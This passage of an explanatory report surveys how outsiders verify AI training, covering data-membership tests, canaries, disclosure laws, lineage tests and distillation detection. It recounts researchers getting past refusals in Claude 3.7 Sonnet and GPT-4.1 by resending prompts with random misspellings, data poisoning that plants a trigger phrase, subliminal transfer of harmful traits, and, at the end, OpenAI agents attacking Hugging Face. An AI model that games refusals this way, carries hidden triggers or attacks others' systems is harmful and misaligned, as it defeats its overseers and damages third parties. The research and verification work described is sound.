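According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), verifiers could soon build on the trusted hardware already on sale, but making it strong enough to enforce rules against a determined cheat needs more research. The paper also describes a proposed security processor that would sit beside the AI chip, keep track of the chip's computations and training data, and erase its own secret keys if someone tried to break in. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think purpose-built chips are six to ten years away, and doubt that countries would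 base an international agreement on hardware from a handful of companies.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic and re-running random samples of the work on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The verifier could then check a developer's secret data and code without being able to take them away. The proposal keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they become practical.

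### Why reinforcement learning is harder to check

Most of these methods rely on a list of training examples that the developer can fix in advance, which reinforcement learning doesn't have. The model attempts a set of tasks, a program or another model scores its answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next set of answers, so the training data at each step depends on every earlier step.

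A verifier has to check where the answers used in training came from as well as how the weights changed. Suppose a developer generates 16 answers to each task, but trains on and records only the four that show a habit it wants to encourage. Every recorded update will still replay correctly. To prevent this, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer commit to the random seeds and settings used to generate the answers. With the same seeds and weights, deterministic software should produce the same answers, so a verifier could ask for the missing 12. Without deterministic software, the verifier would have to check the recorded text token by token, as Token-DiFR does for a served model.

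The verifier also has to check the scores. This is fairly easy when a fixed rule decides them, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with these tasks. If another model gives the scores, the verifier needs that model's weights and evidence of how its developer trained it. Many methods also use a frozen earlier copy of the model to keep the new one from changing too much, and the verifier has to identify that copy.

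Tasks that involve the outside world are harder still. If an agent learned by browsing live websites, the verifier cannot restore those sites to the state they were in during training. The verifier can replay the update from the recorded pages, but needs other evidence that the websites returned those pages.

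## Finding out what data a model was trained on

Replaying a training run requires the developer's records, and novelists or newspapers that suspect a developer of using their work will rarely get them. They usually have only the finished model and whatever the developer has published about the data. How useful these are depends on whether they want to show that the developer used a particular text, that the developer did not use it, or that a list of training data is complete.

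| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used this text | A long passage that the model recites; a planted string that it recognises; an entry in a certified training log | A complete, certified training log without the text |
| The developer did not use this text | A complete, certified training log without the text | Any good evidence that the developer used it |
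| This is the whole dataset | A certified record of every training step, from the random starting weights to the released model | One text that the developer used and left off the list |

Questioning the model can support the claim that the developer used a text. It can only refute the other two claims, because a model that shows no sign of knowing a text may still have trained on it.

### Getting the model to recite a text

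The most persuasive evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. Researchers usually take 100 tokens of a text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it writes the other 50 (about 37 words). A model is very unlikely to do this by luck. Even if it gave each correct token a probability of 90%, it would get all 50 right only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the time.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for memorised text from 200 books in Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have trained on. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the first few words were enough to extract almost the whole book.

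Closed models have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent the request again with random misspellings and capital letters until one version worked. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

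| Model | Share of the book extracted | Altered requests needed | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. The researchers tried 11 books still in copyright, and most attempts yielded 10% of the text or less.

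A failed extraction is very weak evidence that the developer did not use a book. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue its opening. But the models also failed to continue *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to go on after reproducing the first chapter of *Harry Potter*.

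### How long a match has to be

Short matches can make a model appear to have memorised far more than it has. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books after being fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into full prose. The books were not in the fine-tuning data.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes that figure. The figure counts any five consecutive words that match the book, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts were detailed summaries of the same excerpts, so a model could produce some matches by rearranging names and phrases from the prompt. Liu and Mireshghallah also did not test books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how many matches occur without memorisation.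 For 24 of the 243 pairs of book and model, they reported coverage of 20–51% although no reply contained a matching passage of more than 20 words.

Cooper accepts the longest passages, some hundreds of words long, as genuine extraction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the developers used some of these books, but not that the models can reproduce most of the books' text.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much the length of the reproduced text matters. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training data ended. When the model had to write the next 10 tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages right, but the false-positive rate, estimated from the newer passages, was 1.84%. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

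By comparing a book with unseen text, a verifier who can read a model's token probabilities may also find memorisation that a customer using the chat service would miss. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the researchers used Llama 3.1 70B's token probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to write each passage. They removed quotations from older works from a newer novel by the same author, then found that passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* were more likely than anything left in the newer novel. But passages covering only 12.3% of the book were likely enough to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

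### Membership inference

Membership inference looks for a weaker sign, that the model finds a text slightly more predictable than it would if it had never trained on it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used it on classifiers, including one trained on hospital records, where merely being in the data can reveal something private. For a language model, the verifier takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token and averages these over the text. A high average may only mean that the text is easy to predict, so the better methods subtract the average from a reference model that has not seen the text:

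score = average under the tested model − average under the reference model

The verifier concludes that the developer trained the model on the text if the score is above some threshold. This test requires token probabilities, and therefore at least grey-box access.

Early results looked better than they should have because of how the benchmarks were built. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles written before 2017 as examples of training data and articles written after 1 January 2023 as examples of unseen text. The two groups mention different events and use different words. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple program that only counted words, without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, much better than the best membership test on the same benchmark.

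Wang and colleagues built a fairer benchmark from models whose developers had published the checkpoints and the order of the training data. They took a checkpoint from partway through training and compared texts the model had already seen with texts it was about to see. Since the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only by chance. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published methods did significantly better than guessing at telling the two groups apart.

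With enough reference models, the signal is detectable but still weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, each on a different random part of the data. Under normal training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for their largest model, which had about a billion parameters. Training a smaller model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

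### What one reading leaves behind

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the signal more directly in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, replacing some passages with documents of their own. To choose these, they matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then picked one from each pair at random. The reference model came from the developer's original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the replaced passages.

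Training once on a new document made each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average. When documents were compared in pairs, the one added to training gained more than its partner 85.4% of the time. But individual documents varied so much that a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate caught only 3.8% of those the model had trained on. This test used a better reference model than any real verifier would have, and without a reference model, no method caught more than 1.6%.

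At these rates, a negative result is almost worthless. If a verifier starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the developer used a document, a negative result lowers it only to

0.962 ÷ (0.962 + 0.99) ≈ 49%

The reliability of a positive result depends on the base rate, which is the share of tested documents that the developer used in training. If that share is 1 in 500, more than 99% of positive results can be wrong.

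Some documents are easier to detect. With separate thresholds for each source, the test caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Repetition also makes detection easier. The test caught 14% of scientific papers that the model had trained on twice, 41% after four times and 79% after eight. These last three figures are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs, but they suggest that a verifier is more likely to detect a text that many websites have copied than one that appeared once.

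But copies also make a positive result harder to interpret. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) finds that standard tests cannot distinguish a particular text from close variants of it. If a news agency's story appeared on fifty websites, some with a licence and some without, an outsider cannot tell from a high test score which copy the developer used.

### Why nobody can bound the false accusations

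Even a test that does well on a benchmark may be unreliable as evidence against a particular developer. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can know the test's false-positive rate for a large commercial model. Measuring that rate requires knowing how the model would have scored a text if the developer had left it out of the training data. A verifier would have to retrain the model many times without the text, but outsiders usually know neither the full dataset nor the training method, and could not afford the retraining if they did.

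Verifiers therefore use other texts instead, ones that the model has certainly not seen. Texts written after the training data ended, like those in WikiMIA, differ from earlier texts in date and style. Texts from just before and just after that date are more alike, but the developer may have stopped collecting from that source a year earlier, in which case neither group is in the training data.

Unpublished drafts avoid the date problem, but they can produce a false positive against a developer who never trained on the published text. Zhang and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because its training data would include Wikipedia and fan sites that mention him.

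Banaei and colleagues found the same effect on a smaller scale. Training a model on scientific papers also made similar papers they had left out more predictable to it. That gain was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from training on a particular paper. A verifier with no unseen papers from the same field to compare against could easily mistake a model's familiarity with the subject for evidence that the developer had trained it on the paper.

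Later work has tried to limit the error rate. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues rank a suspect passage among many comparable passages that the model has not seen. An unseen passage would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 such passages. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) and *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) aim to limit the share of wrong identifications among all the texts a verifier names as training data.

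The ranking method's guarantee holds only if the suspect passage would have been just like the comparison passages had the developer not used it. Zhang and colleagues say outsiders cannot check this assumption. A strict limit on errors can also prevent a verifier from identifying any training data. When Banaei and colleagues applied a 5% limit to their basic score, it identified no documents, even when the model had trained on half of the candidates.

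The objection mostly doesn't apply to long extracted passages. Zhang and colleagues accept these as sound evidence of training because a model would have a negligible chance of producing a passage that long word for word if it hadn't been trained on it.

### Dataset inference

A publisher with thousands of articles can combine many weak signals. *Dataset inference* asks whether a developer used a collection, and does not try to say which items. In the method that *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes, a trusted third party such as a law-enforcement body gets grey-box access and runs the test:

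1. The owner hands over two sets of texts: published ones that the developer may have used, and comparable ones that it cannot have used, such as unpublished drafts.
2. The third party calculates several membership scores for every text.
3. It uses part of each set to learn which combination of scores best separates the two.
4. It applies that combination to the remaining texts and tests whether the average for the published ones is higher than chance would explain.

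A simple version shows why this works better than testing a single document. Suppose a verifier has 13 pairs like those in the OLMo experiment, and the published text scores higher in 11 of them. If the developer had used none of the texts, each pair would be a coin toss, and the chance of 11 or more heads in 13 tosses is

(78 + 13 + 1) ÷ 8,192 ≈ 1.1%

Banaei and colleagues calculate that their version of the test needs 13 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That figure depends on their near-perfect reference model. With a more realistic reference, an earlier public checkpoint, the test needs 87 pairs.

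The method assumes that the two sets would score alike if the developer had used neither. This assumption can fail because finished articles are usually more polished than drafts, and other websites quote them. Collecting more texts then makes the verifier more confident in the wrong answer, because such differences affect the whole set in the same direction.

*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version of dataset inference that needs only the model's outputs, but it can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the collection. A developer that trained on a fifth of a newspaper's archive might therefore go undetected.

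### Planting a random string

A *canary* solves the problem of comparison by creating the alternatives in advance. Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether developers train on its website:

1. It generates 1,000 random strings of the same length and format.
2. It picks one at random and hides it in the code of a web page, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. It keeps the other 999 secret.
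3. It gives a court or auditor a commitment to the full list and to its choice.
4. When a new model comes out, it measures how probable the model finds each of the 1,000 strings in the same surrounding text, and ranks them.

If the planted string comes first, either the model trained on it or the newspaper was lucky. If the model had not trained on the string, the chance of it coming first would be 1 in 1,000.

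This figure is valid because the newspaper chose the planted string at random. Even if the developer never used the page, the model may assign some strings higher probability than others, perhaps because they contain common pairs of letters, and one of the 1,000 will rank highest. But in that case nothing in the model depends on the newspaper's choice, so the chance that the newspaper planted the highest-ranked string is 1 in 1,000, whichever string that is and however the developer trained the model. Calculating this chance doesn't require training another model.

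If the verifier accepts any of the top k places among N strings, the false-positive rate is at most k ÷ N. Accepting the top 10 of 1,000, for example, gives a rate of at most 1%. This calculation would fail if a person had picked the string because it looked random, since a model might be biased toward the same kinds of strings. It would also fail if the string meant something that other websites might repeat.

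The verifier has to count every attempt. If a newspaper runs the test separately on 100 pages, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%. But two strings from two independent lists would both come first by luck only one time in a million.

A planted string that ranks 400th does not prove that the developer left the page out of training. The developer may have removed hidden text while cleaning the page, or training on the string once may have left no trace in the model. Planting the string on many pages makes the model more likely to memorize it, but also makes software that deletes repeated text more likely to find it. A positive result shows only that the string reached the training data. The string may have come from another site that copied the page, and the developer may not have used the articles around it. A developer that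 controls the API could also falsify the probabilities it returns.

Owners can hide a similar signal throughout their text with a watermark. A secret random key divides all words into "green" and "red", and the owner's software slightly favours green words when it writes or rewrites an article. If a model later uses more green words than expected by chance, it was probably trained on watermarked text. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this can work when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. But the owner has to add the signal before publication, so neither method can help with a novel that is already published.

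### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. In the official template, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of web domains they collected from, by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer. Private and licensed data need only a general description. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach it since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

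Under California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, the approximate amount, when it was collected, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Developers do not have to list websites or individual works.

A newspaper can look for its own domain in an EU summary. If the domain is listed, the developer has admitted collecting from it, which is stronger evidence than a membership test could provide. If it isn't, the developer may still have collected from it, because the summary leaves out 90% of domains, or the newspaper's articles may have arrived in a public dataset or through sites that copied them. Most small publishers therefore can't use a summary to confirm that a developer did not use their work.

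Outsiders also cannot confirm that a summary is complete, because neither law makes developers show the public the data behind it. At most, they could prove a summary false by showing that the model had learned a canary from a source the developer says it excluded. If the laws also required a commitment to the full list of files, a later inspector could at least confirm that the developer had not edited the list since.

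Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that open-source developers are ahead of the big companies on transparency. It criticises the EU template but calls the mandate the best chance for now of learning what leading models train on. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that such policies often fall short of their aims. An individual author usually wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular book, and a summary by domain or dataset will rarely show that.

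### Why a true list may not settle safety

If a developer published a complete list of the model's training data, a verifier could use it to answer questions about copyright or privacy, but could learn much less from it about whether the model is safe. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, points out that the same data can produce both a hiring system that discriminates and one that doesn't, depending on how the developer uses it. Inspecting the data can show how carefully the developer collected and cleaned it, but the verifier has to test the model to learn how it behaves.

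A small number of harmful documents can also change how a model behaves. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase. The number needed hardly changed with the size of the model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

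A verifier who reads a random 0.1% of the documents has only a modest chance of finding even one of the 250:

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

For the largest model, 0.1% of the data is about 260 million tokens, the length of about 2,600 novels. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one planted document, the verifier would have to read about 1.2% of the documents, the equivalent of about 31,000 novels. A program could scan everything, but someone would have to specify what it should look for. A few hundred plausible articles that recommend an unsafe piece of software would not be as easy to spot as gibberish.

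The experiment did not test models as large as today's leading ones, and making a model produce gibberish is simpler than making it carry out a plan. But an attacker could easily put 250 pages on the web, and a summary that names only datasets and domains would look the same whether or not the training data included those pages. Even a certified training log would help only a verifier who already knew the wording of a poisoned document and could search for it.

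Sometimes even a close reading of the training data would not reveal a problem. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still began to give harmful answers.

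A verifier who inspected those files would have found only numbers and could correctly have reported that they contained nothing harmful. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different starting models, so it is useful to know which model generated the data. The EU template has a place for developers to name the models that generated their synthetic data, while California's law only requires them to disclose whether they used any.

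## Tracing a model to the model it came from

Many developers fine-tune, shrink or merge models that someone else has published instead of training one from scratch. The resulting model can inherit properties its developer doesn't know about. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can truthfully list every document it used without knowing what data the original was trained on or whether it has hidden backdoors. The company may also be bound by the original's licence. A model's origin also matters because subliminal learning depends mainly on whether the student and the teacher come from the same starting model.

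A verifier therefore needs to know a model's lineage, meaning which earlier models it was copied, fine-tuned or distilled from. Public records are a poor guide to lineage. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) counted 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026 and cites a finding that more than 60% of the site's models document no parent. Hugging Face does not check the parents that developers do name.

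### Testing whether two models had separate starts

Training from scratch starts from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from another model's trained weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to test whether two models are related. Its null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to disprove, is that the two sets of weights are independent because each model had its own random start. Two models with separate random starts count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one learned only from the other's outputs.

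The test relies on the order of a layer's hidden units, the small processing elements inside it. This order is arbitrary. If someone swaps two units along with all their connections, the model gives the same outputs as before. Two independent models therefore have no reason to have similar units in the same positions, but fine-tuning leaves every unit where it was. The test works as follows:

1. The verifier takes the same layer from both models. Each row in its table of weights belongs to one hidden unit.
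2. The verifier calculates the cosine similarity between every row in one model and every row in the other. This is 1 if two lists of numbers are exactly proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
3. A program pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. The verifier measures how closely the positions of the paired units agree: whether the first unit tends to pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on.
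5. The verifier repeats this for every layer and combines the results.

If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely. With five units there are 120 possible pairings, so all five would line up by luck once in 120 tries. All ten units in a layer of ten would line up once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units. The p-value is the chance that independent models would line up at least as well as these two do. It is valid whatever data the developers used and whatever the second developer did, as long as the first developer's training method treats all hidden units alike, as the common methods do.

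Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs. When compared with Llama 2, four models derived from it had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while four unrelated models had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. One of the derived models had been trained further on more than a third as many tokens as Llama 2 itself. Comparing the models' predictions was much less reliable. CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, but its predictions differed from Llama 2's more than those of some unrelated models did.

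### Pruned and disguised models

A cheat can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for such cases. In the layers they study, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a cheat apparently has to shuffle both sets the same way to keep the model's outputs unchanged. The verifier pairs the units twice, first using the activations from one set and then those from the other, and checks whether the pairings agree.

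This test still worked after the researchers retrained any one of these layers from scratch. It also works on pruned models, which developers make by removing parts of a larger model. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had probably used to make Llama 3.2 3B, although Meta cut the number of hidden units per layer from 14,336 to 8,192. The second test does not guarantee a valid p-value, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked like valid p-values. Neither test shows whether one model is the other's parent or both come from a third.

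*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a method that can also undo some more complicated disguises and calculate a p-value. The method made no mistakes on a public benchmark, but Zhang and Goldstein warn that it might miss some combinations of disguises. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tracks how a model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer, and reports that this pattern survives fine-tuning, pruning, merging and shuffling.

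Bin Adil and Aamir's tool provides a quick first check. It samples 100–300 megabytes of a model's weights, instead of downloading the full 15 gigabytes or so, and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. This takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. In a trial on 15 real models, the tool found all 13 true parents and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated or wrong candidates. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a false-match rate of almost 3%.

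### A high score that proved nothing

Similarity scores can mislead a verifier who does not know how similar unrelated models are. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the South Korean company Sionic AI, suggested that another Korean company, Upstage, had built its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, by China's Zhipu AI. Upstage had entered Solar in a government project for independently developed models. Ko cited the similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the values inside each layer. KoreaTechDesk reported a cosine similarity of 96.8%, while Sionic's later account gave 0.99.

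Digital Today reports that Upstage replied the next day by showing its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government. Upstage's chief executive objected that the LayerNorm weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model, and that cosine similarity was the wrong measure because independent models also score high on it.

A small example illustrates the second objection. The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises while the other falls. The score is high because all the numbers are positive and close to 1, as many LayerNorm weights are. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them gives the Pearson correlation, which is −1 here.

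Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeats the analysis with this correction and reports a correlation of about 0.01 between Solar and GLM. Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, had a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a correlation of about 0.02 with each of them. INTELLECT-3, which its developer had fine-tuned from GLM, scored about 1.0 on both measures. Sionic concluded that LayerNorm weights alone could not settle the question and recommended stronger tests. The new analysis removed the evidence against Upstage but did not prove that Solar was independent. The logs and checkpoints could provide stronger evidence of independence if someone replayed parts of the training.

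Another entry in the same project failed the corrected test. Newsspace (2026) reports that the image-processing part of Naver's model had a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98% with the same part of Alibaba's Qwen. According to Asia Business Daily, the government eliminated Naver on 15 January after deciding that its use of Chinese weights broke the independence rule. Upstage advanced to the next round.

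In July 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer of a model. The patterns in Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, compared with 0.3–0.7 for most pairs of models. But some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9, and the method does not give a p-value for shared descent. Huawei's laboratory denied building Pangu by further training another company's model (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The analysis was later removed from the code-sharing site GitHub.

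### Tracing a model through its outputs

A verifier often cannot get the suspect model's weights. For example, Meta requires products built on Llama 3 to acknowledge this, but a company could offer the model through a chat service without doing so. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such cases. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which the erased writing often remains faintly visible. The traces that training text leaves in a model, which can also help to check a training log, similarly fade as training continues, so the model tends to predict text from late in training slightly better than earlier text.

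The original developer takes a large sample of its training passages and notes when its own model trained on each. It then measures how probable the suspect model finds each passage and subtracts an unrelated reference model's result, as in ordinary membership inference. If the suspect descends from the developer's model, passages from later in training should tend to score higher. Because the developer shuffled the data at random, the scores of an independently trained model should not correlate with the training order, so the test gives a valid p-value even if both developers used the same data.

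The correlation is usually only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many passages. If the correlation is 0.01, testing 100,000 passages gives a p-value of about 0.0008, and testing a million gives about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, that other developers had fine-tuned from OLMo and from Pythia, another family with published training data. All but six had p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less. Three of the Pythia models largely escaped detection, but they had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Another Pythia model was probably mislabelled. Its documentation says it was trained on data without duplicates, but the test matched it to the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

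The test is harder without token probabilities, and harder still if the verifier cannot choose the prompts:

| What the verifier has | Model tested | Text needed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A fine-tuned OLMo 7B | 1 million passages of 64 tokens | 10⁻²³ |
| Replies to chosen prompts, without probabilities | OLMo 7B | 3 million prompts, one reply each | 0.00016 |
| The same, with four replies to each prompt | OLMo 7B | 12 million replies | 0.0000006 |
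| Only text the model has written, compared with the training data | Pythia 6.9B | 1.3 million tokens | 0.025 |
| The same | Pythia 6.9B | 19.2 million tokens | 0.0003 |
| Only text the model has written, compared with retrained copies | OLMo 2 7B | 640 tokens | 0.0014 |

The passage count in the first row comes from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives a smaller figure. The last three rows give typical results from repeated trials.

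In the last method, the developer repeats the final stage of training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the suspect text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. This method needs little text but a lot of computing. In experiments on very small models, it stopped working well once the suspect's maker had fine-tuned the model on about 1% as many documents as the original training used. Querying a model is cheaper, and Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a test with 8 million short passages would cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

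The training order can be public, but it must be genuine, because a dishonest accuser could query the suspect model and then invent an order that fits its answers. To rule this out, the developer can publish a commitment to the order before the suspect model appears. A developer that does not want to reveal all its data can disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Fingerprints planted before release

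A developer can make its model easier to trace by planting a fingerprint, an unusual behaviour that copies are likely to inherit. The simplest kind is a secret prompt that gets a secret reply. The developer has to plant it before release, so fingerprinting cannot help trace models already in circulation.

Newer methods use less conspicuous signals. *KinGuard* (2026) adds a fingerprint by training the model further on a special set of texts, then tests whether a suspect model recognises them. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a model that organises its conclusions in particular ways when it answers questions on a chosen subject. The owner asks a suspect model ordinary questions on that subject and counts how often the patterns appear. The method identified the fingerprinted model in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, with no false alarms among the unmarked models tested.

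*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) presents a method that doesn't require changing the owner's model. The owner uses the model to construct questions with a limited set of possible answers, then checks whether the suspect model shares its unusual preferences. An owner who chose the questions after seeing the suspect's answers could make almost any two models look related, so the owner should commit to the questions and expected answers in advance and also test them on unrelated models.

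### Distillation

Distillation can copy much of a model's behaviour without copying any weights. A company can collect another model's answers through an API and use them to train its own model, starting from different random weights. An independence test will then correctly show that the two models' weights are unrelated, so passing the test does not show that the company developed its model's abilities itself.

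Similar answers are weak evidence of distillation, because models trained on similar data also behave alike. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a small Pythia model's outputs matched those of an independently trained model more closely (0.80) than those of its own fine-tuned version (0.77). An earlier test based on such similarities would have wrongly identified the independent pair as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

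*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing the student with the model it was before distillation, to see what the training changed. That requires the earlier model, which a closed developer may never have released. The paper also notes that most leading models may already have learned from one another's outputs, so clean examples for testing a detector are hard to find. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports 100% accuracy using only outputs, by training imitations of the teacher and the student and comparing how the imitations work internally. But its students were all versions of one small model. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) uses the student's weights to pick the most likely teacher from a list, which can mislead a verifier if the real teacher is not on the list.

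A teacher model's developer can get better evidence by watermarking the model's answers. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained a Llama 3 8B student on 40,000 texts from a watermarked teacher. Its detector flagged about 80% of that student's own texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from a student whose teacher had no watermark. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested detection on students with 24 different designs. When the teacher's answers were less random, its method still flagged every student under one form of watermark, but only about half under another.

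A watermark in the student's writing shows that the student probably learned from the teacher's text, but not how the student's developer got it. The developer may have collected it from public websites without querying the teacher. Only the teacher's provider can check this directly, by searching its access logs for the accounts that requested the text, the prompts they sent and the dates. If thousands of accounts with the same payment details sent millions of systematic prompts shortly before the student's release, that would be strong evidence of deliberate copying.

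Even complete logs do not record what a customer did with the answers. To find out, a verifier would have to compare the logged answers with the student's training data, and so would need records from both companies. The provider is also the accuser, so the verifier should examine the original logs rather than a summary.

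## Inspecting the developer's records and interviewing its staff

Developers keep access logs and other records private. METR, which has examined non-public material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has provided much of the public evidence on how well outsiders can check such records and question the staff who made them.

### What only the records show

Customers cannot test some models because the companies that built them never release them. About 95% of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that it also has an internal model it does not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon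 filters off*.

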